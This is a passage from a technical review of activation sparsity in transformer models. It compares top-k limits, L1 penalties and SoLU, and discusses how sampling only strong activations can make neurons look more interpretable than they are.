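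Paulo and colleagues sampled from the full range, which helps explain their low scores for neurons. Their top-32 rule doesn't avoid the problem, because it compares a neuron with the others in its layer on the same token. A neuron can be among the top 32 even when its activation is weak compared with its activations on other tokens.

Toy models of superposition predict this pattern for neurons with one main feature and several weaker ones. Testing only the strong activations in a sparse architecture could therefore make its neurons look cleaner than they are.

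Many transcoder features closely match a single neuron in both their input and output directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski call these neuron features. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3, they produced 58% of all feature activations in the 1B model and 83% in the 27B model. In one layer of the 4B model, the typical neuron feature fired about a third as often as the neuron it matched. Neuron features were much rarer in early layers, which fits the finding by Gurnee and colleagues that superposition is greatest there.

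Some concepts have no neuron of their own. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect 1,500 common two-word phrases. The best neuron for each phrase separated texts containing the phrase from texts without it almost perfectly, scoring 0.988 out of 1 on average. But these neurons mainly responded to something else. The text that activated each one most strongly contained its phrase in close to 0% of cases, compared with 75.6% for transcoder features.

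In another example, a prompt asks Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red". Three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 respond, but none is dedicated to the colour, so someone reading the neurons one at a time would not find one for "red". Transcoder features that combine two to four neurons do isolate the colour, though Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents such features or the transcoder creates them.

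## Ways of enforcing activation sparsity and how much they change

Researchers enforce activation sparsity mainly by capping the number of neurons that can be active on each token or by adding a term to the training loss that penalizes activations. How much either method changes a model depends on how much sparser it makes the activations than ordinary training does.

### Keeping the k largest activations

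Li and colleagues built Top-k Transformers, which are ordinary transformers with one extra step after the activation function in each MLP layer:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{Top}_k(a)_i\, v_i, \qquad a_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x)$$

Top_k keeps the k largest of the N activations and sets the rest to zero. For example, with k = 2, (3, 1, 0.5, 0) becomes (3, 1, 0, 0).

This guarantees that no token has more than k active neurons in a layer, even at the start of training. But if ReLU has already left fewer than k neurons active on a token, the extra step changes nothing.

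A neuron that the rule keeps receives its usual gradient, while one that it drops receives zero gradient, even if its activation was positive. The neuron with an activation of 0.5 in the example would receive a gradient from this token in an ordinary ReLU layer, but not in the top-k layer. A neuron whose activation is never among the k largest receives no gradient at all, so it stays dead unless the other neurons' activations fall or the layer's inputs change.

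Top-k also makes the output jump. If the activation of 0.5 rose to just above 1, its contribution would go straight from 0 to 1. You, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Spark Transformer*, a Google design for faster models, note that such jumps may make gradient descent work less well. Their version calculates a threshold θ for each token, subtracts it from every neuron's input p_i and replaces negative results with zero:

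$$z_i = \max(p_i - \theta,\, 0), \qquad \theta = \text{mean}(p) + Q\!\left(1 - \tfrac{k}{N}\right)\text{std}(p)$$

Q is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. Keeping 8% of neurons active requires Q(0.92), which is about 1.41, so a neuron stays active if its input is more than 1.41 standard deviations above the layer's average. The number of active neurons is only approximately k, but each output rises smoothly from zero. Because the threshold θ depends on every neuron's input, an inactive neuron can also receive a small gradient through it, but that gradient reflects the neuron's effect on the other neurons, not whether its own output would be useful.

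### Penalizing activations

The other method adds the average size of the activations to the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \ell + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{LTN}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|a_i^{(l,t)}\right|$$

Here ℓ is the ordinary prediction loss, L the number of layers, T the number of tokens in the batch and λ the strength of the penalty. The penalty is called an L1 penalty because it uses the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries.

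An L1 penalty does not set how many neurons are active on each token. A model can activate hundreds on one token and almost none on the next, and researchers learn the average only after training. The penalty also measures the size of activations rather than how many there are. A model can therefore lower it by shrinking a neuron's input weights and enlarging its output weights, without making the neuron fire less often. Weight decay, a common training method that shrinks large weights, limits this rescaling.

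For an active neuron, the penalty adds a constant c = λ/(LTN) to the gradient ∂ℓ/∂a_i. Gradient descent therefore lowers an activation unless raising it would reduce the prediction loss by more than c per unit. Because c is the same for an activation of 0.01 as for one of 10, weak activations that contribute little tend to fall to zero.

An inactive neuron gets no gradient from either the task loss or the L1 penalty. Once training has pushed a neuron below ReLU's threshold on every token, only a change in the layer's inputs can reactivate it. L1 penalties and top-k limits can therefore both produce dead neurons.

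The two methods are also mathematically related. Suppose we want non-negative numbers z_i that stay close to the inputs p_i but have a small sum, so we minimize

$$\theta \sum_i z_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (p_i - z_i)^2$$

Setting the derivative for each z_i to zero gives z_i = p_i − θ, or zero if that is negative. You et al. point out that the Spark Transformer uses the same operation. Its top-k rule in effect solves a small L1 problem on every token, adjusting the penalty so that about k neurons stay active.

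*Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification* (2026) compares how many neurons die under top-k and under an L1 penalty in networks trained on small sets of artificial images. On one dataset, top-k left 34.4% of neurons dead and L1 left 41.7%. On another, L1 left 90.6% dead. The L1 networks were also sparser, so these results don't show that L1 kills more neurons at the same sparsity.

Researchers who train SAEs often try to revive dead units. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) used top-k SAEs and counted a unit as dead if its activation had not been among the k largest for 5 million inputs. It added a loss computed from the dead units with the largest activations, which gave those units gradients again. Even so, the sparsest SAEs may have been unable to revive their dead units.

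### Limits close to the natural level

Li and colleagues found that T5 performed about as well with k = 64 as with no limit. In T5-Base, k = 64 allows 2.1% of the 3,072 neurons in each layer to be active, compared with an average of 2.7% (83 neurons) without a limit. The image classifier ViT needed k = 256, and its accuracy still fell by about 0.3%. That limit allows 8.3% of its neurons to be active, more than the 6.3% that are active without a limit. Li and colleagues did not retune other training settings, so better results may be possible.

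A limit so close to the natural level unsurprisingly does little harm to performance. But the natural level is an average across layers, and the limit affects some layers much more than others. Without a limit, T5-Base's sparsest layer has about 34 active neurons on an average token, so k = 64 rarely affects it. The densest layer has about 369, and the same limit would remove more than four-fifths of them. Even a layer whose average is below 64 will exceed 64 on some tokens. This could also explain why ViT lost a little accuracy under a limit above its average.

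Top-k removes the smallest activations, so the loss of so many neurons in the densest layers is less drastic. In one of the ReLU models Luo and colleagues tested, most of the neurons with nonzero outputs were dispensable.

The limit has its largest effect at the start of training. About 1,536 neurons per layer are active in an untrained T5-Base, and k = 64 sets 96% of them to zero. In ViT, Li and colleagues found that k = 64, 128 or 256 barely slowed training, even though fewer neurons receive gradients. They suggest that this is because ordinary training soon makes most neurons inactive anyway.

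### What a modest limit changes

Limiting the number of active neurons to slightly below its natural level can still change how a model behaves. Li and colleagues compared a ViT trained on ImageNet-1k without a limit, which has about 174 active neurons per layer, with a version limited to 128. They also trained versions with an L1 penalty and others with an L2 penalty, which squares activations and so penalizes large ones most.

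The table shows accuracy on ordinary images and on images with added Gaussian noise. Calibration error is the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better.

| Model | Active fraction | Accuracy | Accuracy with noise | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ViT | 5.67% | 74.85% | 39.54% | 8.42% |
| Top-128 | At most 4.17% | 74.83% | 42.29% | 7.48% |
| L1, λ = 0.001 | 5.39% | 75.03% | 42.42% | 7.75% |
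| L1, λ = 0.01 | 4.52% | 74.98% | 42.78% | 6.86% |
| L1, λ = 0.1 | 3.34% | 74.55% | 41.90% | 6.28% |
| L1, λ = 1 | 1.60% | 73.21% | 40.26% | 6.34% |
| L2, λ = 0.1 | 4.43% | 74.67% | 40.48% | 7.64% |

The top-k limit left ordinary accuracy unchanged and improved the other two results. It also helped when some training labels were wrong, raising accuracy from 59.44% to 62.13% with 40% of the labels replaced at random and from 25.35% to 30.80% with 80% replaced. In the 80% case, the model without the limit began to memorize the wrong labels after about 45,000 steps and got worse on new images, while the model with the limit kept improving until the end of training.

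The number of active neurons doesn't explain these gains well. The weakest L1 penalty silenced only about nine more neurons per layer but improved accuracy on noisy images slightly more than the top-k limit did. The L2 model was a little sparser than the L1 model with λ = 0.01 but handled noise less well. Li and colleagues infer that suppressing small activations matters more than shrinking large ones.

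None of these tests measures interpretability. A classifier could be robust to noise and still have neurons that each respond to several unrelated things. Li and colleagues discuss interpretability only in their review of earlier work, where they cite softmax linear units as evidence that enforced sparsity makes more neurons interpretable.

### Going far below the natural level

A stronger penalty can make a language model's activations far sparser than ordinary training does. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues trained gated ReLU models with 0.5 to 2 billion parameters. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, an average token activated 911 of the 5,632 neurons per layer (16%) without a penalty, and 29 (0.5%) with a penalty weight of λ = 2 × 10⁻⁵.

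The penalty raised the loss from 2.255 to 2.297, while average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests fell only from 46.4% to 46.2%. The small drop in accuracy understates the harm, because the rise in loss corresponds to a 4.3% increase in perplexity, more than four times what Luo and colleagues allow when they count dispensable neurons. There was also little room to strengthen the penalty, since accuracy fell to 44.8% with λ = 3 × 10⁻⁵.

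With the weaker of these penalties, more than 30% of the neurons were dead, meaning they did not fire once in a training step of about a million tokens. Most died within the first 1,000 of 30,000 steps. The remaining neurons are therefore less selective than the figure of 0.5% suggests. With at most about 3,900 live neurons per layer, a live neuron fires on average at least once in 136 tokens, which is still often enough for it to have more than one narrow meaning.

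Cetin and colleagues tried two ways of preventing dead neurons. In the first, they trained without a penalty for 5,000 steps, then phased it in gradually over the next 5,000. In the second, they partly reset dead neurons after every step by shrinking their gate weights by 10% and adding a little random noise. This gives a dead neuron another chance to fire on some tokens and receive a gradient.

| Training method | λ | Active neurons per layer | Loss | Accuracy |
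|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 911 | 2.255 | 46.4% |
| Constant penalty | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 29 | 2.297 | 46.2% |
| Constant penalty with resets | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 29 | 2.298 | 46.6% |
| Gradual penalty | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 108 | 2.293 | 45.9% |

Both methods almost eliminated dead neurons. The gradual penalty left far more neurons active, even though its final strength was 15 times as high. This suggests that early training strongly affects how sparse a model can become. Resetting kept the average at 29, so a model can be this sparse without a large share of dead neurons. But the loss did not improve, which suggests that the revived neurons did little that the others were not already doing.

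The same penalty left fewer neurons active per layer in larger models: 39 at 0.5 billion parameters but only 24 at 2 billion. Layers were equally wide in all the models, but the larger models had more of them, so the total number of active neurons rose from about 310 across 8 layers to about 910 across 38. Someone tracing a prediction would have more neurons to examine in the larger model, as in Gemma 3, though far fewer than in a model trained without a penalty.

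### Reading the number of active neurons

An L1 penalty lets the number of active neurons vary between tokens. Cetin and colleagues studied this variation by running the model with 29 active neurons per layer on about a million tokens. The fewest neurons were active on pieces of web addresses, such as "doi" and "nih", and on the beginnings of contractions, such as "doesn", where the next token is easy to predict. The most were active on informative words such as "Vermont", "Greeks" and "formaldehyde". Activity was also much higher at the very start of a text, where the model has little context.

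Cetin and colleagues conclude that sparsity provides "an interpretable lens on model behavior". However, they measure how many neurons are active, not which ones or what each responds to. These counts suggest where the model does more computation, but they would look the same if every neuron were polysemantic. A strict top-k limit would hide much of the variation in counts between tokens, because many tokens would reach the same maximum.

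The pattern across layers is harder to interpret. Of the 28 layers, activity was highest around layer 13 in the model without a penalty, around layer 6 in a less heavily penalized one, and in both the second and last layers in the most heavily penalized one. Cetin and colleagues consider the peak around layer 6 consistent with earlier evidence that models do much of their reasoning and recall of facts at that depth. But the models that peaked around layers 6 and 13 scored almost the same on the tests, so the layer with the most active neurons is not a reliable guide to where a given ability is located.

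The moving peak also shows that the penalty changed how the model distributed its activity across layers, rather than only removing the weakest activations. Findings about neurons in a heavily penalized model may therefore not apply to the ordinary model it replaces.

### Sparse activations in released models

Google's Gemma 3n, a widely available family of models, enforces activation sparsity. Hugging Face's documentation, *Gemma3n*, gives a default configuration with 95% sparsity in the first 10 of 35 layers, which leaves about 820 of 16,384 neurons active in each, and no limit in the other layers. The purpose appears to be efficiency, since Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3n model card* describes the models as designed for devices with limited resources.

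The Spark Transformer, a research model, enforces sparsity in every layer, also to increase speed. Chong You and colleagues trained it with the data and procedure used for Gemma 2 2B, allowing about 8% of the 13,824 neurons in each layer to be active. It performed nearly as well as Gemma 2 on standard tests and generated text up to 1.79 times as fast on a CPU. In short training runs, limits between 5% and 10% gave similar results, while a 3% limit made predictions worse.

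How much a limit raises the loss also depends on the rest of the layer. When You and colleagues applied a top-k limit of 8% to Gemma 2's usual MLP layer, the loss increased noticeably. The Spark version avoids most of this increase by splitting the layer's input in two, using one part to choose the active neurons and the other to compute the second factor of their activations. You and colleagues introduced this split to save computation and were surprised that it also improved the model's predictions.

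These limits are close to the sparsity that some models reach with no limit imposed. In Nemotron-H-8B, which Zhu and colleagues measured, squared ReLU alone leaves 7.3% of neurons active on average. Models built for interpretability are much sparser. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, allow only 8 of 8,192 neurons to be active, or 0.1%.

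## How enforced sparsity can hide features

A rule that makes activations sparse acts just after the activation function. If a later step can undo the rule, neurons may look easy to interpret where the rule applies even though the model still uses features that no single neuron clearly represents. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) describes the best-documented case, an activation function designed to make neurons more interpretable.

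### How SoLU favours single neurons

GELU is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x), where the sigmoid is a fraction between 0 and 1 that depends only on the neuron's own input. The softmax linear unit (SoLU) replaces the sigmoid with a softmax, which depends on every neuron in the layer:

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x), \qquad \text{softmax}(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Here x is the list of the neurons' inputs to the activation function, and the multiplication is separate for each neuron. The softmax fractions add up to 1, so a larger fraction for one neuron leaves less for the others. The table gives three examples for a layer with four neurons, with rounded values.

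| Input | Softmax fractions | SoLU output |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (0.95, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02) | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (0.48, 0.02, 0.48, 0.02) | (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02) |

SoLU barely changes a feature that strongly activates one neuron, but it shrinks a feature spread over four neurons much more. For example, the vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length, but SoLU shortens the first by about 5% and the second by 75%. This creates pressure during training to give a feature its own neuron if it needs to be preserved.

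Unlike ReLU or a top-k rule, SoLU doesn't set the weaker activations to exactly zero. It only makes them small.

### The performance cost and the repair

With SoLU alone, neurons seemed much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, and the gap was wider for larger models. Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm, a standard normalisation step, between SoLU and the neurons' output weights. With this change, models with 10 million to 50 billion parameters matched the loss of ordinary models between 5% smaller and 5% larger. SoLU models did better on arithmetic and worse on trivia questions, with no consistent difference on other tasks.

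Models with similar test results can still differ internally. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) joined parts of small SoLU and GELU models with a trained linear map. This revealed differences between their layers that ordinary tests did not easily detect. The paper conjectures that SoLU reduces how much a layer can represent.

Elhage and colleagues added LayerNorm because they thought it might correct the scale of the activations and make training easier. They later came to believe it helped at least partly by allowing superposition through small activations. On this view, performance fell when SoLU suppressed superposition and recovered when LayerNorm made it possible again. They consider this circumstantial evidence that superposition exists. But LayerNorm could also have made training easier, as they first intended, and the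 loss figures can't separate the two effects.

### Why LayerNorm restores suppressed features

LayerNorm subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry and divides the result by their standard deviation. Leaving out the learned scaling that follows, this is

$$\text{LN}(z) = \frac{z - \text{mean}(z)}{\text{std}(z)}$$

Multiplying z by a positive number α multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by α, so LN(αz) = LN(z). The denominator of the softmax is a single number shared by all the neurons on a token. LayerNorm therefore cancels it:

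$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x)) = \text{LN}\!\left(\frac{x \cdot e^{x}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}\right) = \text{LN}(x \cdot e^{x})$$

The denominator in SoLU makes the neurons compete, but it doesn't affect what the model computes after LayerNorm. It affects only the activations before LayerNorm, which Elhage and colleagues examined. They point out that one could train a model with x · eˣ and switch to SoLU afterwards without changing its predictions.

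For example, suppose a layer has eight neurons. Feature A gives neuron 1 an input of 4, and feature B gives neurons 5 to 8 an input of 2 each, so the two input vectors have the same length.

| Features present | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 on neuron 1, 0 elsewhere | 2.6 on neuron 1, −0.4 elsewhere |
| B | 0.44 on neurons 5–8, 0 elsewhere | 1 on neurons 5–8, −1 elsewhere |
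| A and B | 2.5 on neuron 1, 0.17 on neurons 5–8, 0 elsewhere | 2.6 on neuron 1, −0.3 on neurons 5–8, −0.5 elsewhere |

After SoLU, the activations for B are about an eighth as strong as the activation for A, so someone looking for strong activations would probably miss them. After LayerNorm, the vectors for A and B again have the same length, and B can affect the model's output as much as A can.

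When both features are present (last row), the gap between B's neurons and the silent ones falls from 2 to about 0.2, while A's neuron stands out as clearly as before. Similarly, Elhage and colleagues suspect that in their models, features aligned with single neurons dominate whenever they are present, and features spread over many neurons have a large effect only when no aligned feature is active.

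LayerNorm preserves part of SoLU's effect. In x · eˣ, doubling an input from 2 to 4 makes the output about 15 times larger, so the model still gains by concentrating a feature on one neuron. This could explain why the neurons remained easier to interpret after LayerNorm was added.

### The blinded test

Three of the researchers judged the neurons without knowing which model each came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron, reading roughly 20 passages on which it fired strongly. They marked it as interpretable if a single rule or category, such as any phrase about music, explained at least 80% of its strongest firings. They did this for five model sizes, judging 60 neurons from an ordinary model and 60 from a SoLU model at each size.

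In the four smaller model sizes, with 1 to 40 layers, Elhage and colleagues judged about 35% of the ordinary neurons and 60% of the SoLU neurons interpretable. In the largest, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the figures were 33% and 42%. With 60 neurons per model, the gap at the largest size is only about five neurons, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise. Another possibility is that SoLU has less effect in very deep models.

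A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so LayerNorm alone may account for roughly half the gain. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 60 neurons.

One of the three evaluators found a larger benefit than the other two, judging about 20% of ordinary neurons interpretable instead of 40%, but the same 60% of SoLU neurons. This evaluator seemed less willing to overlook weak activations. SoLU neurons might hold up better under stricter standards, or the larger benefit might arise because SoLU shrinks weak activations before anyone sees them. A strict evaluator would then find fewer of them to object to, even if the model still used them.

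### What appears after LayerNorm

To look for hidden features, Elhage and colleagues collected passages from the full range of each neuron's activations, before and after LayerNorm. For neurons that had seemed interpretable, many more of the passages collected after LayerNorm didn't fit the apparent meaning, especially among the weak activations.

Elhage and colleagues examined one neuron more systematically. It responds to the words "left" and "right", especially when they describe parts of the body. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description. Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to "left" and "right" after LayerNorm than before it, as one would expect if other features were also weakly activating the neuron. But the researcher knew which examples came from after LayerNorm, which could have biased the sorting. The team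 acknowledges this but considers the effect too striking to dismiss.

Weak activations in an ordinary layer matter less than strong ones because they contribute little to the output. Bricken and colleagues similarly argue that, for SAE features, it matters most to interpret the strong activations correctly. This argument fails for SoLU with LayerNorm. If every neuron is weakly active on a token, LayerNorm scales up all their activations, so one that looked negligible can have a large effect on the output.

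### Why strong activations are a poor guide

Elhage and colleagues later added a caveat about their test to their paper. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning when strongly active would usually have one meaning in general. Further experiments made them doubt this, particularly when researchers optimize a model to give strong activations a single meaning. They now think the test is probably a poor guide for designing monosemantic models.

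SoLU shows why optimization makes the problem worse. It treats strong and weak activations differently, so the strong ones can become cleaner even if the weak ones don't. The 60% result therefore measures the share of neurons whose strongest activations have a common theme, not the share that have a single meaning.

When Bricken and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features the following year, they divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them, because they had found that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic in their strongest examples. Even good SAE features become less specific at lower activations. When the Arabic script feature was strongly active, 98% of the tokens were Arabic script, compared with 25% when it was barely active.

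Image networks show the same problem on a larger scale. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) reports that about 85% of 128 randomly chosen units were polysemantic when researchers considered all activation strengths. An earlier study that looked only at the highest activations found 31%. Because the figures come from different studies, the weaker activations may not account for the whole gap.

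A neuron's weak activations can also represent different concepts from its strong ones. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found that different concepts often occupy different parts of a single neuron's activation range in language models. One neuron's weaker activations tended to involve world news, and its stronger ones science and technology. Someone who read only the strongest examples would miss the world news.

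The choice of texts also affects how people interpret a direction. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), people interpreted the same directions in BERT very differently depending on which dataset the most strongly activating examples came from.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, explain that comparing a description with a neuron's strongest activations doesn't show whether the description also covers the weaker ones, or whether the neuron fires on every input that matches the description. They propose measuring the correlation between the description and the neuron's activation over all inputs. For the image networks they studied, they estimate that labelling every image would cost about $600 per description, which helps explain why researchers have preferred to look at a few strong examples.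 Choosing the most informative images for people to label reduced the cost about thirtyfold.

### A net gain or a false sense of understanding

Elhage and colleagues still consider SoLU an improvement overall, and the best evidence for this is the features they found with it. Before SoLU, they had made almost no progress understanding early-layer neurons. In SoLU models, they found three separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, none of which fire on the English word.

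At least one feature found in SoLU models has support that doesn't depend on strong activations. A neuron in a one-layer SoLU model fires on base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and symbols. As expected, its output weights make similar mixed-case strings more likely to come next. Bricken and colleagues later used an SAE to find a base64 feature in an ordinary one-layer model. The neuron that tracked this feature most closely also responded to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses. SoLU therefore seems to have produced a neuron for a real feature that is hard to see in an ordinary model's neurons.

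SoLU may make some features clearer by making others harder to find. Elhage and colleagues suspect that many features are still spread over several neurons, that the model needs them to predict well, and that they are harder to study than in an ordinary model. Someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could miss these features and wrongly conclude that they had found every feature.

The performance lost by using SoLU alone suggests how important the hidden features might be. If LayerNorm restored performance mainly by letting these features through, they improve performance as much as making the model 1.4 to 2 times larger. If it mainly made training easier, they could matter much less.

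The two readings are compatible because a neuron can meet one standard of monosemanticity and fail another. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* distinguishes several standards, including whether a unit fires on a coherent set of inputs and whether it plays a single causal role. A SoLU neuron can fire strongly on one kind of text and still help represent other features when LayerNorm enlarges its weak activations.

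SoLU helps researchers discover some of a model's features, but it can mislead those who need to show that a model does not represent a particular feature, because the absence of a matching neuron proves little. This is also true of an ordinary model, but there the many unreadable neurons make it obvious that some features have not been identified.

### What makes hiding possible

SoLU could hide features because it shrank weaker activations without setting them to zero, a later step enlarged them, and the evaluators looked only at strong activations before that step. An exact top-k rule removes the first and most important of these conditions by setting every activation outside the top k to zero.

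| Condition | SoLU with LayerNorm | Exact top-k |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed activations keep some information | Yes, they are small but not zero | No, they are exactly zero |
| A later step can restore that information | Yes, LayerNorm enlarges them | No, there is nothing to restore |
| Researchers judge neurons by strong activations | Yes | Depends on the test |

In the model that Korznikov and colleagues trained, the neurons apply ReLU, then a top-k rule sets all but eight activations to zero, and the result goes to the output weights with no normalisation step in between. Even with one, all the zeroed neurons would have the same value. Their outputs wouldn't show which of them had come close to firing, so no feature could pass through them to later layers.

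An L1 penalty falls between the two. With ReLU, it can produce exact zeros, but it allows the rescaling described earlier, in which larger output weights make up for small activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, explains that researchers typically prevent this in SAEs by fixing the length of each output direction.

Exact zeros don't ensure that each neuron has one meaning. Bricken and colleagues found polysemantic neurons even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time. But if a neuron in such a model responds to unrelated features, anyone who samples all of its activations will see this.

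Sampling activations of all strengths is still necessary under top-k. Korznikov and colleagues tested their descriptions on active examples chosen in proportion to activation strength, so weak activations had less influence on the scores. They also published examples at several strengths for 20 neurons. One neuron fires most strongly on the word "lesson" when a character learns one, and at about a tenth of its maximum on closely related phrases such as "learned that". Another fires on the colon or dash before a surprising object appears in a story. At about a tenth of its maximum, it fires on words such as "that" and "it" in sentences where the connection to a surprising object is much less clear.

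These weak activations are less worrying than those in SoLU models. No LayerNorm enlarges them, so each adds only about a tenth as much to the layer's output as the neuron's strongest activation does.

### What could still escape an exact limit

A top-k rule limits how many neurons are active in an MLP layer, but it doesn't control how the model uses those neurons or what happens in the rest of the network. The ways features could be hidden, described below, are mostly inferred from how transformers work, and a model won't necessarily use them.

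A model could represent a feature by a combination of active neurons. Suppose neuron 1 firing alone represents rain, neuron 2 firing alone represents music, and both firing together represents birthdays. A later layer can tell the three apart. Someone who read all of neuron 1's activations would notice that it responds to both rain and birthdays. But if birthdays activated both neurons at only a third of their usual strength, neuron 1's strongest examples would show only rain, and neuron 2's would show only music.

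The strength of an activation could also carry information. Top-k selects which neurons are active, but each active neuron can still take any positive value, and a later layer could respond differently to weak and strong activations.

Researchers have observed something similar in concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of named concepts, such as whether a bird has a red beak, and then use only those predictions to choose an answer. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) shows that predictions with intermediate values can carry extra information about the answer or about other concepts. Converting each prediction to a yes or no prevents this.

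*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for such leaks by shuffling the concept labels between training images, so that the labels no longer describe the images, and retraining the model. A model that relied only on the meaning of its concepts would then perform at chance. One of the tested designs leaked strongly because its final step could read information about the answer from continuous concept values. These models classify images using human-named concepts, so the result shows that activation strengths can carry hidden information, but not that sparse language models use them this way.

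Features can also bypass the MLP neurons. The top-k rule doesn't apply to attention layers, and anything an MLP layer doesn't use stays in the residual stream, where later layers can still read it. A feature without a neuron could therefore come from an attention layer and reach the model's output without activating any MLP neuron.

The residual stream must also store many features in overlapping directions. In the model that Korznikov and colleagues trained, the stream has 256 dimensions, but each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons that write to it. At most 256 of these neurons' output directions can be perpendicular to one another. Even if every neuron had a single meaning, its output would overlap with that of many others in the stream.

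One experiment by Korznikov and colleagues suggests that a prediction can depend on more than the neurons a researcher identifies. For the prompt "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons were enough to give the word "mirror" 96% of the probability it has in the full model. But when they set only those three neurons to zero, "mirror" kept 91% of its original probability. Removing a circuit of 20 neurons still left 63%.

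They conclude that the model has redundant pathways for this prediction. The test doesn't show whether these run through other MLP neurons, which a researcher could examine the same way, or through attention and the residual stream. The "mirror" prompt was also unusual. Across 16 prompts, removing a 20-neuron circuit left a median of 12% of the original probability, so most of these predictions depended heavily on the circuit.

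## Enforced sparsity compared with dense baselines

To test whether limiting active neurons makes a model easier to understand, researchers need to train a comparable model without the limit and evaluate both in the same way. Korznikov and colleagues made this comparison for their Sparse Transformer, whose top-k rule lets at most 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer fire on a token.

### Scores for sparse and dense neurons

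The Sparse Transformer has five layers and a residual stream with 256 dimensions. Each MLP layer has 32 neurons per residual stream dimension, about eight times the usual ratio. The model was trained on TinyStories, a collection of short stories that use a small child's vocabulary.

Korznikov and colleagues measured how well a written description of a neuron predicts where the neuron fires. Guessing scores 0.5. The Sparse Transformer's neurons scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for a dense transformer that predicts text equally well and 0.667 for a dense transformer with the same number of neurons.

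The equal-loss baseline matters because a sparse model that predicted text badly might be easy to interpret only because it had learned little. The equal-width baseline tests whether the extra neurons account for the gain. The score rises by 0.062 from the equal-loss dense model to the equal-width one, and adding the limit raises it by another 0.199. By this calculation, width without a limit explains about a quarter of the total gain.

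This is good evidence that width alone doesn't make neurons readable. But width may matter much more once a limit is in place, because each neuron in a narrower layer with the same limit would have to cover more contexts. The equal-width dense model presumably predicts text better than the sparse one, because it has as many neurons and no restriction on them. So no single baseline matches the Sparse Transformer in both loss and width.

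Korznikov and colleagues plot how sparse the dense models are without any limit, but give no figures in the text. If the wide dense model were about as sparse as the ReLU models that Luo and colleagues trained, 6% to 8% of its neurons would be active, or roughly 490 to 660 per layer. That would be 60 to 80 times as many as the top-k rule allows. The scores would then compare emergent sparsity with a limit that allows far fewer active neurons, and would not show whether a limit of a few hundred neurons helps.

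About 3.5% of the sparse neurons were dead, compared with more than 30% in the L1-penalized models that Cetin and colleagues trained without resets. The average live neuron fires about once in 990 tokens, but individual rates differ widely. The neuron that fires on the colon or dash before a surprising object is active on 0.45% of tokens, while one that fires on "sure" in phrases such as "made sure" is active on only 0.01%. The "sure" neuron's output direction favours "to" far more than any other token, so both what triggers it and what it predicts are interpretable.

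Korznikov and colleagues also found a power-law relationship between width, sparsity and loss, which indicates that a moderate increase in width can offset the loss added by extreme sparsity. This suggests a way to build larger sparse models, since extra neurons that stay inactive need little computation if the hardware can skip them. However, the relationship comes from small models trained on children's stories, and Korznikov and colleagues leave larger models to future work.

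### How far the scores can be trusted

The test drew its active examples in proportion to activation strength. Suppose a neuron fires on 100 tokens, with a strength of 1 on ten of them and 0.1 on the other 90. The strong activations add up to 10 and the weak ones to 9, so about 53% of the active examples would be strong. A description that fitted every strong firing and no weak one would therefore match about 53% of the active examples, compared with 10% if they were drawn uniformly.

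The score of 0.866 could therefore make the sparse neurons look closer to having a single meaning than they are. The gap between the models isn't necessarily overstated, though. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons in dense models become noticeably harder to tell apart when weak activations count fully, so the same sampling probably inflates the dense baselines' scores too, perhaps by more.

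Rare firing alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though it might make neurons easier to describe. When Paulo and colleagues kept only the most active neurons of an ordinary model, the neurons' scores hardly improved. The Sparse Transformer was trained with a limit on active neurons throughout, so its neurons could adapt to it.

The simplicity of the text is a more serious limitation. Korznikov and colleagues say that the neurons specialize in surface patterns, the states of characters and simple storytelling conventions. The 20 randomly chosen neurons they published include one for throwing, one for loud noises and one for dizziness after spinning. A model of this size is too small to learn features for abstract reasoning, world knowledge or long-range dependencies.

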